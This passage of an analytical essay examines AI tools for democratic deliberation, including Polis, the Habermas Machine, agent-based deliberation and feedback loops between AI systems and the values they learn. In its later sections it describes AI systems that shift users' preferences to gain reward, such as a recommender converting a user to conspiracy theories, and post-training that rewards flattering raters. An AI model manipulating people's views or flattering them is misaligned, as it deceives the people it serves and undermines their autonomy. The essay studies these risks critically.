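where $S$ is the number of votes so far, $a$ is the estimated share of people who agree, $p$ is the estimated share who pass, and $E$ measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor helps new statements and fades as votes come in.

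Agreement raises a statement's weight, but disagreement does not. Suppose two otherwise identical statements have ten votes each. If all ten voters agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, $a$ is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second, so the first has 11² = 121 times the weight. With 30 unanimous votes on each, the ratio is 961.

This saves participants from voting on hopeless proposals. But a new goal may well be unpopular at first. In the coastal town, the first ten people to read "We should give up the lowest street" might all reject it, and hardly anyone else would then see it, including residents who might have agreed or wanted to think about it. The software has not always followed this rule. It gave all statements equal weight until January 2018, and did so again between March 2025 and July 2026 because of a programming error.

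### The convener's and participants' choices

Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation. These made up about 18 per cent of the final total in the median conversation, and as much as 77 per cent at the highest. Conveners also added statements later in 61 per cent of conversations.

Polis moderators can reject statements that participants submit, and across 112 conversations they rejected about 45 per cent of them. A few very large conversations raise this figure. In a typical conversation, the share was between 14 and 30 per cent, depending on how open the conversation was to new statements. Polis does not notify participants of what happened to their statements.

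Conveners could abuse this power to remove opinions they dislike. In Gelauff's data, rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes had drawn more passes than other statements, but not clearly more disagreement. This is somewhat reassuring, because we would expect the same pattern if moderators mostly remove statements that people find unclear or irrelevant. But the comparison leaves out statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted, where a council's bias would be hardest to detect.

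Participants shape the map mainly by leaving before they have voted on every statement. The median first visit lasted about four minutes and produced 28 votes, and only 8.5 per cent of people are known to have returned. The median participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements in conversations with a small, fairly fixed set, compared with 15 per cent in conversations where conveners kept admitting new statements. Participants in the conversations with fewer statements also cast slightly more votes, perhaps because they could see they were nearly finished, although Gelauff warns that the data cannot establish the cause.

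If two residents each vote on a random 15 per cent of 200 statements, they will have only four or five in common. The software has to place them on the map with little direct evidence of how far they agree. Blair and colleagues tested how missing votes affect the ranking by hiding some of the votes in the French data. The Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half the votes were visible. When they also imitated the platform's way of choosing statements and hid most of the votes, the ranking tended to run opposite to the one from the complete data. Their pairwise method remained stable. The French data came from elections with 12 or 16 candidates, so the problem may be different in a real Polis conversation. But the median Polis dataset in a public collection contains only 15.5 per cent of the possible votes.

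A council therefore has to choose between a short list of statements, which most residents will finish but the council largely controls, and an open list that almost nobody will finish. It could ease this trade-off by collecting statements openly for a few weeks, letting a mixed group of residents merge the duplicates, and then asking everyone to vote on the same forty statements.

### Revealing goals and composing them

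The developers of Polis want it to shift the power to set the agenda from those who run a consultation to those who take part. To some extent it does, since participants in the Uber conversation wrote most of the statements themselves and supported insurance, which no ministry had proposed to them. A statement that almost everyone agrees with will also score well under nearly any division into groups, so in such cases the map reflects something that people think.

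Results in the middle of the ranking are less secure. Blair and colleagues applied three formulas to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 statements. The top statement under the Polis formula was a worry that customers would face higher prices and go out less. Under a formula based on the less supportive side of each disagreement, similar to Remesh's, it was that no business should pay less than a livable wage. Under the pairwise method, it was that something had to be done about income inequality and that this was a good if imperfect start. Each of these statements could reasonably be called the common ground, and a city council could base quite different policies on them.

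Connor (2026), a linguistic anthropologist, goes further in *Computing consensus* and argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". In Connor's view, the developers have substituted a pattern that a computer finds in people's votes for agreement that people reach by talking. Connor quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. The association tried Polis once and gave it up because the statements Polis listed as consensus had no substantive connection with one another.

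This is a good objection to the word "consensus". Residents who each click "agree" on the same sentence have not reached an agreement with one another, and may have understood it differently. A list of popular statements also may not form a plan. If the town's votes conflict as those of the three residents did, Polis will show the conflict without resolving it. But the votes can still reveal views that people share. Taxi drivers and Uber supporters both wanted insurance, and it was useful for them to know that. vTaiwan also answers part of Connor's complaint by holding meetings after the vote, where people can discuss what they meant.

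A bigger concern for a town reconsidering its goals is that ranking statements by their acceptance across every group will usually favour aims people already share over new ones that ask some of them to give something up. "The council should look after everyone affected by the sea" would probably top the ranking, but it would decide nothing. "We should move the lowest street inland by 2050" would rank low because at least one group would unite against it. This kind of ranking helps restrain a careless majority, but a council that acted only on the top statements might never consider whether to retreat.

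The map may also change the opinions it displays. Small and colleagues hoped that showing people their common ground while they voted would help settle deadlocked issues, but in 2021 they knew of no study that had measured how the map affects behaviour. If it works as they hoped, part of the agreement comes from seeing the map, which is a reason to hide it from some participants at random and compare their answers. This influence need not be manipulation, since participants know they are looking at a summary of votes.

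Because the public may have no settled will before anyone asks, a town should judge an opinion map by whether its results hold up under reasonable changes to the method. The council could publish the votes, its own starting statements and every statement it rejected, and have someone outside the council recalculate the ranking with different groupings and formulas. If rehousing neighbours together ranks near the top each time, residents have good reason to take it seriously as a shared aim. If it ranks first under one grouping and fortieth under another, the council should report both results and put the question to a meeting.

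## Drafting agreement with the Habermas Machine

Polis shows common ground only if a participant has written a statement that expresses it. AI mediators such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine try to write that statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

### From five opinions to one statement

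Participants usually form a group of five, but they never talk to one another. Some human mediators work in a similar way, meeting each party privately before they propose something that everyone might accept. For a single question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
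3. A smaller model predicts from each participant's opinion how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning draft. It repeats the drafting and counting to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same counting rule selects one.
6. Each participant privately criticises the selected statement. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.
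7. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that people in one of the experiments saw four statements at a time. If each of the four came from a new set of 16, the machine generated 64 drafts and discarded 60 before anyone could vote on them.

The researchers trained both models on data from earlier participants. The drafting model learned from statements that people had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from people's rankings. For each participant, the predicting model gives every draft a score. If drafts $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the training assumes that the participant prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

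$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Suppose five residents of the town have written their opinions and the machine has written three drafts. Under draft A, the town would retreat by 2050. Under draft B, it would retreat once new homes are ready, and under draft C, it would defend every home for another 20 years.

| | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Residents 1 and 2 | A > B > C |
| Resident 3 | B > C > A |
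| Resident 4 | C > B > A |
| Resident 5 | B > A > C |

Draft B beats A by three votes to two and C by four to one, so it wins. The machine counts votes with the Schulze method, which always selects a draft that beats each of its rivals. If no draft does, as in Riker's voting cycle, the method compares chains of victories. The method also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that Resident 5 would rank the drafts A > B > C. Draft A then beats both B and C by three votes to two, and the group gets a fixed date instead of a promise of new homes. Swapping two neighbouring places in one person's ranking has changed the result. Such errors are easy to make, because a predicted ranking leaves out the model's confidence. If the model scored B 0.2 above A for Resident 5, the formula gives a 55 per cent chance that this resident prefers B. The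 count treats that preference as certain, so even if every other prediction is right, there is a 45 per cent chance that A should have won.

The residents can correct the mistake in their own vote if B is among the statements they see, but otherwise they may never learn that B existed. The predictions also matter because the simulated election did the most to produce statements that people endorsed, as the researchers found by removing parts of the system to see what each contributed.

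In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest several remedies. The count could account for uncertainty in the predictions, participants could see and correct the predictions about them, or the machine could present a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. They also warn that a model's predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. These people would then have less influence, even though the software counts every predicted ranking equally.

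Participants could also try to manipulate the vote. If Residents 1 and 2 rank the drafts A > C > B, although they prefer B to C, then C beats B by three votes to two. A still beats C and B still beats A, also by three to two, so B's clear win becomes a three-way tie. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on participants ranking sincerely and that people who use it repeatedly may learn how to influence the result. A group with a house or a street at stake would have more reason to try than the paid volunteers in the experiments.

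### How the machine compared with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

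The machine had a modest lead over amateurs who could not do much of what mediators normally do. They had one attempt at each statement, with no round of criticism, whereas a professional would usually talk to the parties and find out why they objected. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words compared with 105. Length influenced people's ratings, but participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for it.

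Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the machine writes well than that it is fairer than a person. Its more practical advantage is that it takes seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

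The round of criticism helped. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

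### Less division, and at whose expense

The researchers measured division by asking participants, before and after deliberation, whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". To get a group's agreement score, they took the percentages who agreed and disagreed and subtracted the smaller from the larger. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20.

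The score rose by about 8 points on average. It rises by 40 points when one person in a group split three to two joins the larger side, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

Agreement scores did not change among a further 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. In an exploratory analysis, groups also moved closer together when they preferred the human mediator's statement. Working towards a common text may therefore matter more than whether a machine writes it.

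Participants reported no change in their views after 60 per cent of discussions, and a move towards the group's opinion after 30 per cent. Yet after two thirds of discussions they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. This result is impressive, but a town should also be cautious. A system that selects statements for predicted approval will tend to produce ones that people recognise as their own, including people who have not noticed that something they cared about is missing.

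Agreement can also rise because a minority gives way. Opinions moved towards the majority overall. The side that started as the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority side grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

To check whether the statements themselves neglected minorities, the researchers used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers. For each question they drew a line between a sentence that agrees with the position and one that disagrees, then measured where each opinion and statement fell along it. In simplified form, they described the position of a statement as

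$$s = w\,m + (1-w)\,M,$$

where $m$ is the minority's position, $M$ is the majority's and $w$ is the weight that the statement gives to the minority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism gave them somewhat more than a proportional share.

This is encouraging, but the measure shows only how far a statement leans towards yes or no. Suppose the families on the lowest street oppose retreat because they look after one another's children. A statement that supports retreat "with reservations about cost" could lean the right amount while leaving out their reason. The measure is also fairly rough, since how far an opinion leaned explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

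### The test for biased influence

The researchers also recruited 200 people who resembled the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. This "virtual citizens' assembly" met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Its members used the machine in small groups to discuss nine questions. Unlike members of an ordinary citizens' assembly, they did not hear from experts.

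Opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. There was weaker evidence of growing support for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Opinions about Brexit did not change.

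If every group's opinion shifts in the same direction, the machine may have caused the shift. To test this, the researchers counted how many of the statements each group saw were more favourable to a position than the group's median opinion. They checked whether groups that saw more of these statements moved further towards the position. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is not statistically significant.

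Tessler and colleagues conclude that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts, but the test is too weak to establish this. The estimate is compatible with values from slightly below zero to about 0.25. Comparing the groups would not easily reveal a slant that affected every group's statements equally, or a bias in which reasons the machine mentions. All the groups in the assembly used the machine, so the shifts might have other causes, such as having to think about the question at all. Randomly assigning different mediators to groups would be a much stronger test.

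### Use outside the laboratory, and later systems

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) stated that only the designers had used the machine, in their own experiments. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) reported that the designers did not intend to use it publicly. Results from paid volunteers do not show how the machine would perform in a real dispute. Tessler and colleagues themselves ask whether people would take part in good faith if they had something to lose.

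Later researchers have put AI systems into groups whose members do talk to one another. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of three had to identify the best candidate. An AI facilitated the whole group in some cases and individual members in others, and some groups had no facilitation. Facilitating the whole group brought out the most information in this sample. In half of the groups facilitated this way, at least two of the three members ended up with all the information about what made the best candidate exceptional. However, this task had a correct answer, unlike the choice between keeping houses and keeping neighbours together.

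*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a mediator between AI agents that represent individual lawmakers. The agents exchange positions on a bill, and a language model drafts and revises a statement to bridge them. The aim is to preserve differences within a party that its official position would hide. However, the lawmakers themselves are absent from the exchange, a problem the Habermas Machine largely avoids because its participants write and vote for themselves.

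### Agreement without argument

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, examines the machine using Habermas's theory. He grants that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, interprets him as saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another.

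For example, a resident might accept draft B because a neighbour has convinced her that nobody should have to leave before a new home is ready. She might also accept it because a model predicted which wording she would approve of and showed it to her. Her vote is the same in both cases, but only in the first does she agree with her neighbour for a reason the neighbour gave her.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply to most of these critics' objections without naming the critics. On the nature of agreement, they reply that the machine is meant to find only "common ground", meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, perhaps without believing them deeply. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject. This is a good answer if the town uses a statement to prepare a debate, but a poor one if the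 council announces the statement as what residents have agreed to do.

Palomo Hernández's main objection is that participants never argue with one another. They write twice and evaluate the machine's statements twice, always alone, and he concludes that such a process is not deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that privacy has advantages, because people may be more honest if they don't worry about what others think of them. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had influenced the outcome.

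But Tessler and colleagues concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity suffer, and that a policy may fail in practice without them. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in a computing magazine, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships on which deliberation depends. This loss would be serious for the coastal town, because residents who retreat together will have to share building sites, temporary schools and delays for years. The town could reduce the loss by using the machine's draft to start a meeting rather than to replace one.

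Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine takes people's preferences as given and merely maximises approval, whereas deliberation should help people reflect on what to prefer. The criticism about maximising approval better fits an earlier version from 2022, when the designers experimented with adding up predicted levels of agreement. The 2024 version counts rankings, so it does not maximise a sum of satisfaction. But it still takes preferences as given, because it searches for the statement that best fits what people have already written.

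Participants did change their minds, but Palomo Hernández attributes this to a machine's calculation of what they would accept, not to an exchange of arguments. The experiments cannot settle whether that is right. The statements contained reasons from other participants, which may have persuaded people, but people may also have changed their views because a statement looked like the view of the group. Researchers could test this by giving some groups the winning statement with its reasons and others only its conclusion. If both sets of groups changed their views equally, the reasons probably had little effect.

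Tessler and colleagues would like to add a stage in which an AI system helps each person learn about the issue, test their assumptions and express their view before the group begins. This would give people more opportunity to reconsider their preferences, but it would also bring back the private, sustained conversations in which language models are most persuasive. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching carries added risks of manipulation.

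Another objection is that the machine has to produce an agreement. Palomo Hernández points out that people can deliberate well and discover that their positions are irreconcilable, but the machine cannot end with that result. Tessler and colleagues answer that a statement could read "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Nothing in the machine's design rules this out, and such a statement would be very useful because residents would learn which question they still had to decide. However, the machine selects the statement it predicts people will rank highest, and they may prefer a pleasant one that hides the disagreement. Zaghouani proposes requiring every draft to include a line naming the unresolved conflict of values, which seems more reliable than hoping that such a line will win the vote.

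### Technical fixes for political conflict

Oleart and Palomo Hernández regard the machine as technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social or political problems. They call the result "deliberation without citizens". In their view, the main weakness of citizens' assemblies is that people take part as individuals, cut off from the parties, unions and movements through which they could exercise power. Making assemblies larger or cheaper would not fix this weakness.

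They support the argument with their observations of a 2023 European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds. The organisers gave participants virtual reality headsets and built a simulated European Commission where they could meet as avatars. But the participants used ordinary video calls, and the headsets mainly created obstacles for older people and those less comfortable with technology. The panel is an example of technology used for its own sake, but it is little evidence about a system that drafts statements.

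Their argument is strongest where a disagreement is about who pays. Suppose the owners of the lowest street want full compensation and taxpayers on the hill want to pay half. A mediator might suggest the phrase "fair compensation", which both sides would endorse, but somebody still has to lose money. A residents' association could organise the owners, hire a lawyer and threaten to vote out the council. Owners who each submit an opinion privately have none of that power, even if the machine gives their opinions extra weight.

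Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine belongs within a larger process and is not a cure for democracy's problems. They also imagine using it in negotiations over party platforms, laws and treaties, and in bodies such as neighbourhood associations and school boards. An organised group could then use the machine for its own purposes, for example by drafting its demands with it before bargaining in the usual way.

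This answers the charge that the machine must replace collective organisations, but it does not show that conveners will use the machine this way. A council in a hurry has an obvious reason to prefer 5,000 separate opinions to one determined association. But Oleart and Palomo Hernández offer no quick way to strengthen parties and unions, and they acknowledge that mass organisations have weakened. A town without strong associations still has to decide about its wall. It could at least let its existing associations submit their own drafts for residents to rank alongside the machine's.

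### Merging small groups in stages

The experiments involved groups of up to five, but a town might want to include thousands. A language model can read a thousand opinions at once, but it is hard to check the statement it returns. The model might attribute to residents a view that none of them expressed. Tessler and colleagues also expect that seeking approval from a very large group could yield short, bland statements.

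They propose merging small groups in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement of common ground for each table. It would then merge the table statements, ten at a time, into ten cluster statements, and merge those into one. This makes 111 statements in all, each based on only ten texts. A resident could compare her table's statement with the opinions behind it, then her cluster's statement with those of its ten tables. This improves on checking one statement against a thousand opinions, though researchers have yet to show that it works in practice.

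The weakness is that small distortions can add up. If each merger kept 90 per cent of the weight that a minority should have, three mergers would keep only 73 per cent, even though each one might look acceptable to the people who checked it. The views of the families on the lowest street could also be lost if they sat one to a table, because each table might treat its single objector as an exception.

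Seating can matter even more. Suppose each merger adopted the majority's position. Six supporters would win a table, six tables would win a cluster, and six clusters would win the final statement. In the most extreme arrangement, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents could decide for all 1,000. Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, and the machine looks for compromises instead of following majorities. Still, agreement at every stage does not guarantee that most residents agree with the result.

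The town should therefore return the final statement to everyone and let them vote on it against at least one alternative. Each table should pass its objections to the next level along with its agreements, so that a concern raised at 40 tables is not lost because no table adopted it.

Residents may also want to know where a phrase came from. Zaghouani proposes that the software link each clause to the contributions that seem to have influenced it. The software would test a link by removing a contribution, generating the clause again and checking whether it changed. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them, and those from under-represented groups would be allowed more challenges. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting another AI system criticise the statements, citing a 2022 experiment in which AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. The two methods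 could be used together, provided that a person decides what to do about the flaws.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

Even with staged merging, thousands of people have to write, read and vote. Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), removes most of this work by letting an AI agent take part on each person's behalf. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins discussions by itself at regular intervals, where it writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the group statements and can propose a new one. The website counts the rankings with the Schulze method and recalculates the winner whenever something changes. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email tells them about one of its recent actions.

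At the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues used software to score the similarity of the opinions in each discussion. The score was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting users began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

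Only 33 of the opinions followed an interview, and users who agree to one may have more unusual views. But the pattern suggests that agents partly express what language models tend to write about a topic. If the town's agents did the same, residents would appear to agree more than they do.

Similar evidence comes from a task with a correct answer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each given one participant's initial answer. The groups of agents reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 or 44 percentage points depending on the type of model. About a fifth of the people had said nothing in their discussions, whereas the agents almost always spoke, but the gap remained when the comparison accounted for this. Agreement among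 the agents also did not mean that they had found the right answer.

Habermolt also faces a trade-off between statements that people recognise as their own and statements that a government could act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using two language models as judges. The site's own method was the most representative but scored only 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on the result. Simply telling a language model to be specific raised this score to between 2.9 and 3.9 but made the statements less representative. The judges disagreed widely about how much less, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The trade-off resembles the one in Polis, whose ranking also favours statements that decide little.

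### Whether absent people can revise their goal

Suppose the residents' agents discuss the seafront overnight and settle on retreat. If the town has agreed to follow its agents, it has formally adopted a new goal. The absence of most residents doesn't by itself make this illegitimate, since parliaments also change national goals without most citizens present. But a councillor who changes her mind can explain what convinced her, and residents can question her and vote her out. Low and colleagues state that agents have no perspectives of their own. The agents may converge on retreat without anyone in the town having come to think anything new.

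This makes Lafont's objection to citizens' assemblies more serious. Citizens outside an assembly have to trust conclusions they did not reach, but they can at least ask neighbours who took part. When AI agents hold the discussion, there may be no such neighbours.

Better prediction would not be enough. Low and colleagues cite a proposal by Jarrett and colleagues that an agent should lead to the same collective outcome as the person it represents. To meet this standard when goals are changing, the agent would have to predict how its user would respond to a neighbour's story or a good objection, and then act on the predicted change. The residents would be following the conclusions of idealised versions of themselves, the test that failed in Elsa's case. Even if the predictions were correct, the residents would have a plan to demolish their street while still holding their old values.

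Users can correct an agent's course by editing what it has written, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked, and a town that took their silence as consent could not tell which. A correction also applies only to what the agent does next, so its earlier opinions still count in other discussions unless the user finds and changes each one.

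Agents can therefore propose a goal, but people have to complete the revision. The agents could search for options overnight and list the strongest objections to each. Residents would then discuss the options, change them and vote on them personally, and an agent's opinion would not count until its user approved it. A resident who argues about the agents' proposal for a month and then votes for it has helped to revise the town's goal, even though she did not come up with the proposal.

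Low and colleagues also suggest asking people who edit an opinion whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their minds. The site cannot currently distinguish the two. Someone who has changed her mind may have begun to revise what she wants, whereas correcting an agent's mistake defends the view she already had.

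## Feedback between AI systems and the values they learn

An AI system that learns from people's opinions may be learning opinions it helped to produce. Suppose the town keeps its system for years. Each spring the system summarises what residents want for the seafront, residents read the summary, and the developer updates the system with what they say next. After a few rounds, the system is learning partly from opinions that its own summaries influenced.

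### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also turn out wrong because people act on them, as when drivers jam a route that was forecast to be clear.

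Developers usually respond by retraining the model on new data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens when they do this repeatedly. In the simplest case,

$$f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the prediction in round $t$, $s$ is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the model's influence.

Suppose the council publishes a forecast of support for retreat. Residents' own circumstances account for 30 percentage points of support, and each point in the forecast adds 0.4 points because some people like to be on the winning side. If the first forecast is 30 per cent, actual support will be 42. If the model is retrained on that result and forecasts 42, support will rise to 46.8, and with repeated retraining both figures settle at 50. The forecast then matches actual support, so further retraining doesn't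 change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Its accuracy would reassure the council, although the forecast produces 20 of the 50 points.

If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the predictions in this example grow without limit. Hardt proves that developers can prevent this by penalising large predictions during training, as long as part of the outcome is independent of the model. The predictions then settle in proportion to that part, even if the model's influence is much stronger. But this result assumes that the model influences everyone equally. If some residents follow the forecast more than others, the forecast can also misstate how their views compare.

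### Whose preferences the system should serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what goal a system acting on people's behalf could have when its actions can change what those people want. In the paper's model, a person has a "cognitive state" at each step, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgments. The system's action can change the world, the cognitive state or both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions, so the same person may score an action differently in different cognitive states.

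The main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he returns to his old outlook. The original Bob scores each showing at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals over three steps are as follows.

| Whose scores count | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing | What the system does |
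|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Converts him |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 | Converts him |

A system that serves Bob's initial preferences could keep him from changing them. Suppose he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. It would keep showing him the theories, and if he lost interest by himself, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again each year might not help, because as long as he is a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely say that he wants the theories.

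An AI system that serves a person's initial preferences can still influence that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his ambition will turn him into a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Existing systems resemble the other two rows. A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period scores each video by the viewer's outlook at the time. In post-training, raters usually judge an answer after reading it, which rewards a model for winning them over by any means, including flattery.

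Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the system had kept playing jazz to someone who was bored by it at first but came to love it, many people would be glad it had. The scores alone are therefore not enough to tell Daniel's case from Elsa's.

They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. For instance, making a system plan only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people, but clickbait is rewarded within a single step. The most cautious objective permits only behaviour that every version of the person would like at least as much as inaction. This would protect Bob from unwanted influence. In the town, however, residents who want to defend every home might come to support retreat, and their present and future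 selves would probably rule out each other's plans. The system would then do nothing, and what happened to the homes would depend on the sea.

### Half a point a round

Bob's system converts him because it gains by doing so, but opinion can also drift when no objective rewards influence. Suppose that support for retreat averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The system's summary always leans five points towards retreat, perhaps because the model is better at expressing arguments for it. After reading the summary, residents move a tenth of the way towards it. If $x_t$ is their average view,

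$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,\big[(x_t + 5) - x_t\big] = x_t + 0.5.$$

Opinion moves half a point a round, from 50 to 60 over twenty rounds. If the council surveys 500 residents each time and their views have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the change between two surveys is about three points. That is much larger than the shift in any one round, so no single round looks alarming.

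Relearning keeps opinion moving because each updated summary stays five points ahead of residents. If the council published one summary at 55 and never updated it, residents would be at 54.4 after twenty rounds and would never pass 55.

These assumptions are pessimistic in two ways. First, the lean in the example always favours the same side. If it were equally likely to favour either side each round, opinion would typically end up only about two points from where it began. Second, nothing in the example pulls residents back toward the view they would hold without the system. If storms, neighbours and their own reflection also closed a tenth of the gap each round, opinion would stop drifting five points from that view. If they closed only a fiftieth, opinion would stop 25 points away.

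Nobody knows how strong this pull is for a question like retreat. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion found no sign that influence accumulated, but its chatbot did not learn from the people it influenced.

### Metrics that replace values

The opposite failure is to keep people's values from developing. Ammann, drawing on earlier work by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes one way this can happen, which she calls value collapse. What people value directs their attention. When they express a value as an explicit measure, they focus more on what it covers and less on everything else, so they are less likely to notice that it leaves out something they care about.

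Ammann expects AI systems to strengthen this effect because they optimise explicit criteria so well. Someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. Software that sorts applications by the firm's existing criteria will reject that candidate, and the firm won't learn that its criteria are wrong. The town would run the same risk with a system that treated "defend every home" as a fixed goal.

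Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a related process with three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings present an explicit version of a value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that area of life.

He describes a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not reached their fitness trackers' daily step count. Groups are vulnerable too. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, warned at length that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became intensely interested in their positions, although no concrete reward depended on them.

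A metric can change behaviour without causing value capture. After a magazine began ranking American law schools, many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, to protect their rank. Their administrators may have kept their values but feared losing donations and applicants. Many prospective students, however, seem to have stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

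Value capture can be entirely voluntary, since people buy fitness trackers to motivate themselves. Nguyen objects that people do better when they adjust their values in light of experience, and that a metric designed for a large institution does not allow this. He is undecided whether value capture also undermines autonomy. Value capture is a hard case for Ammann's criterion, much like Finley's obsession with jazz.

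A town still needs numbers to compare plans and to check what the council has done. Nguyen accepts using a metric as a proxy if people regularly ask whether it serves what they care about. The council could hold such a review every year or two and ask residents what matters to them before showing them any scores.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people could become trapped by their own views if an AI system keeps repeating those views to them. This differs from value capture, in which people adopt somebody else's measure. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or disappear.

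In their mathematical model, one AI adviser talks to $N-1$ people who are all estimating the same unknown quantity. The adviser combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own belief, so they count that belief twice. The adviser then learns the inflated confidence and passes it on. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means full trust. The group becomes confident of a false answer if

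$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

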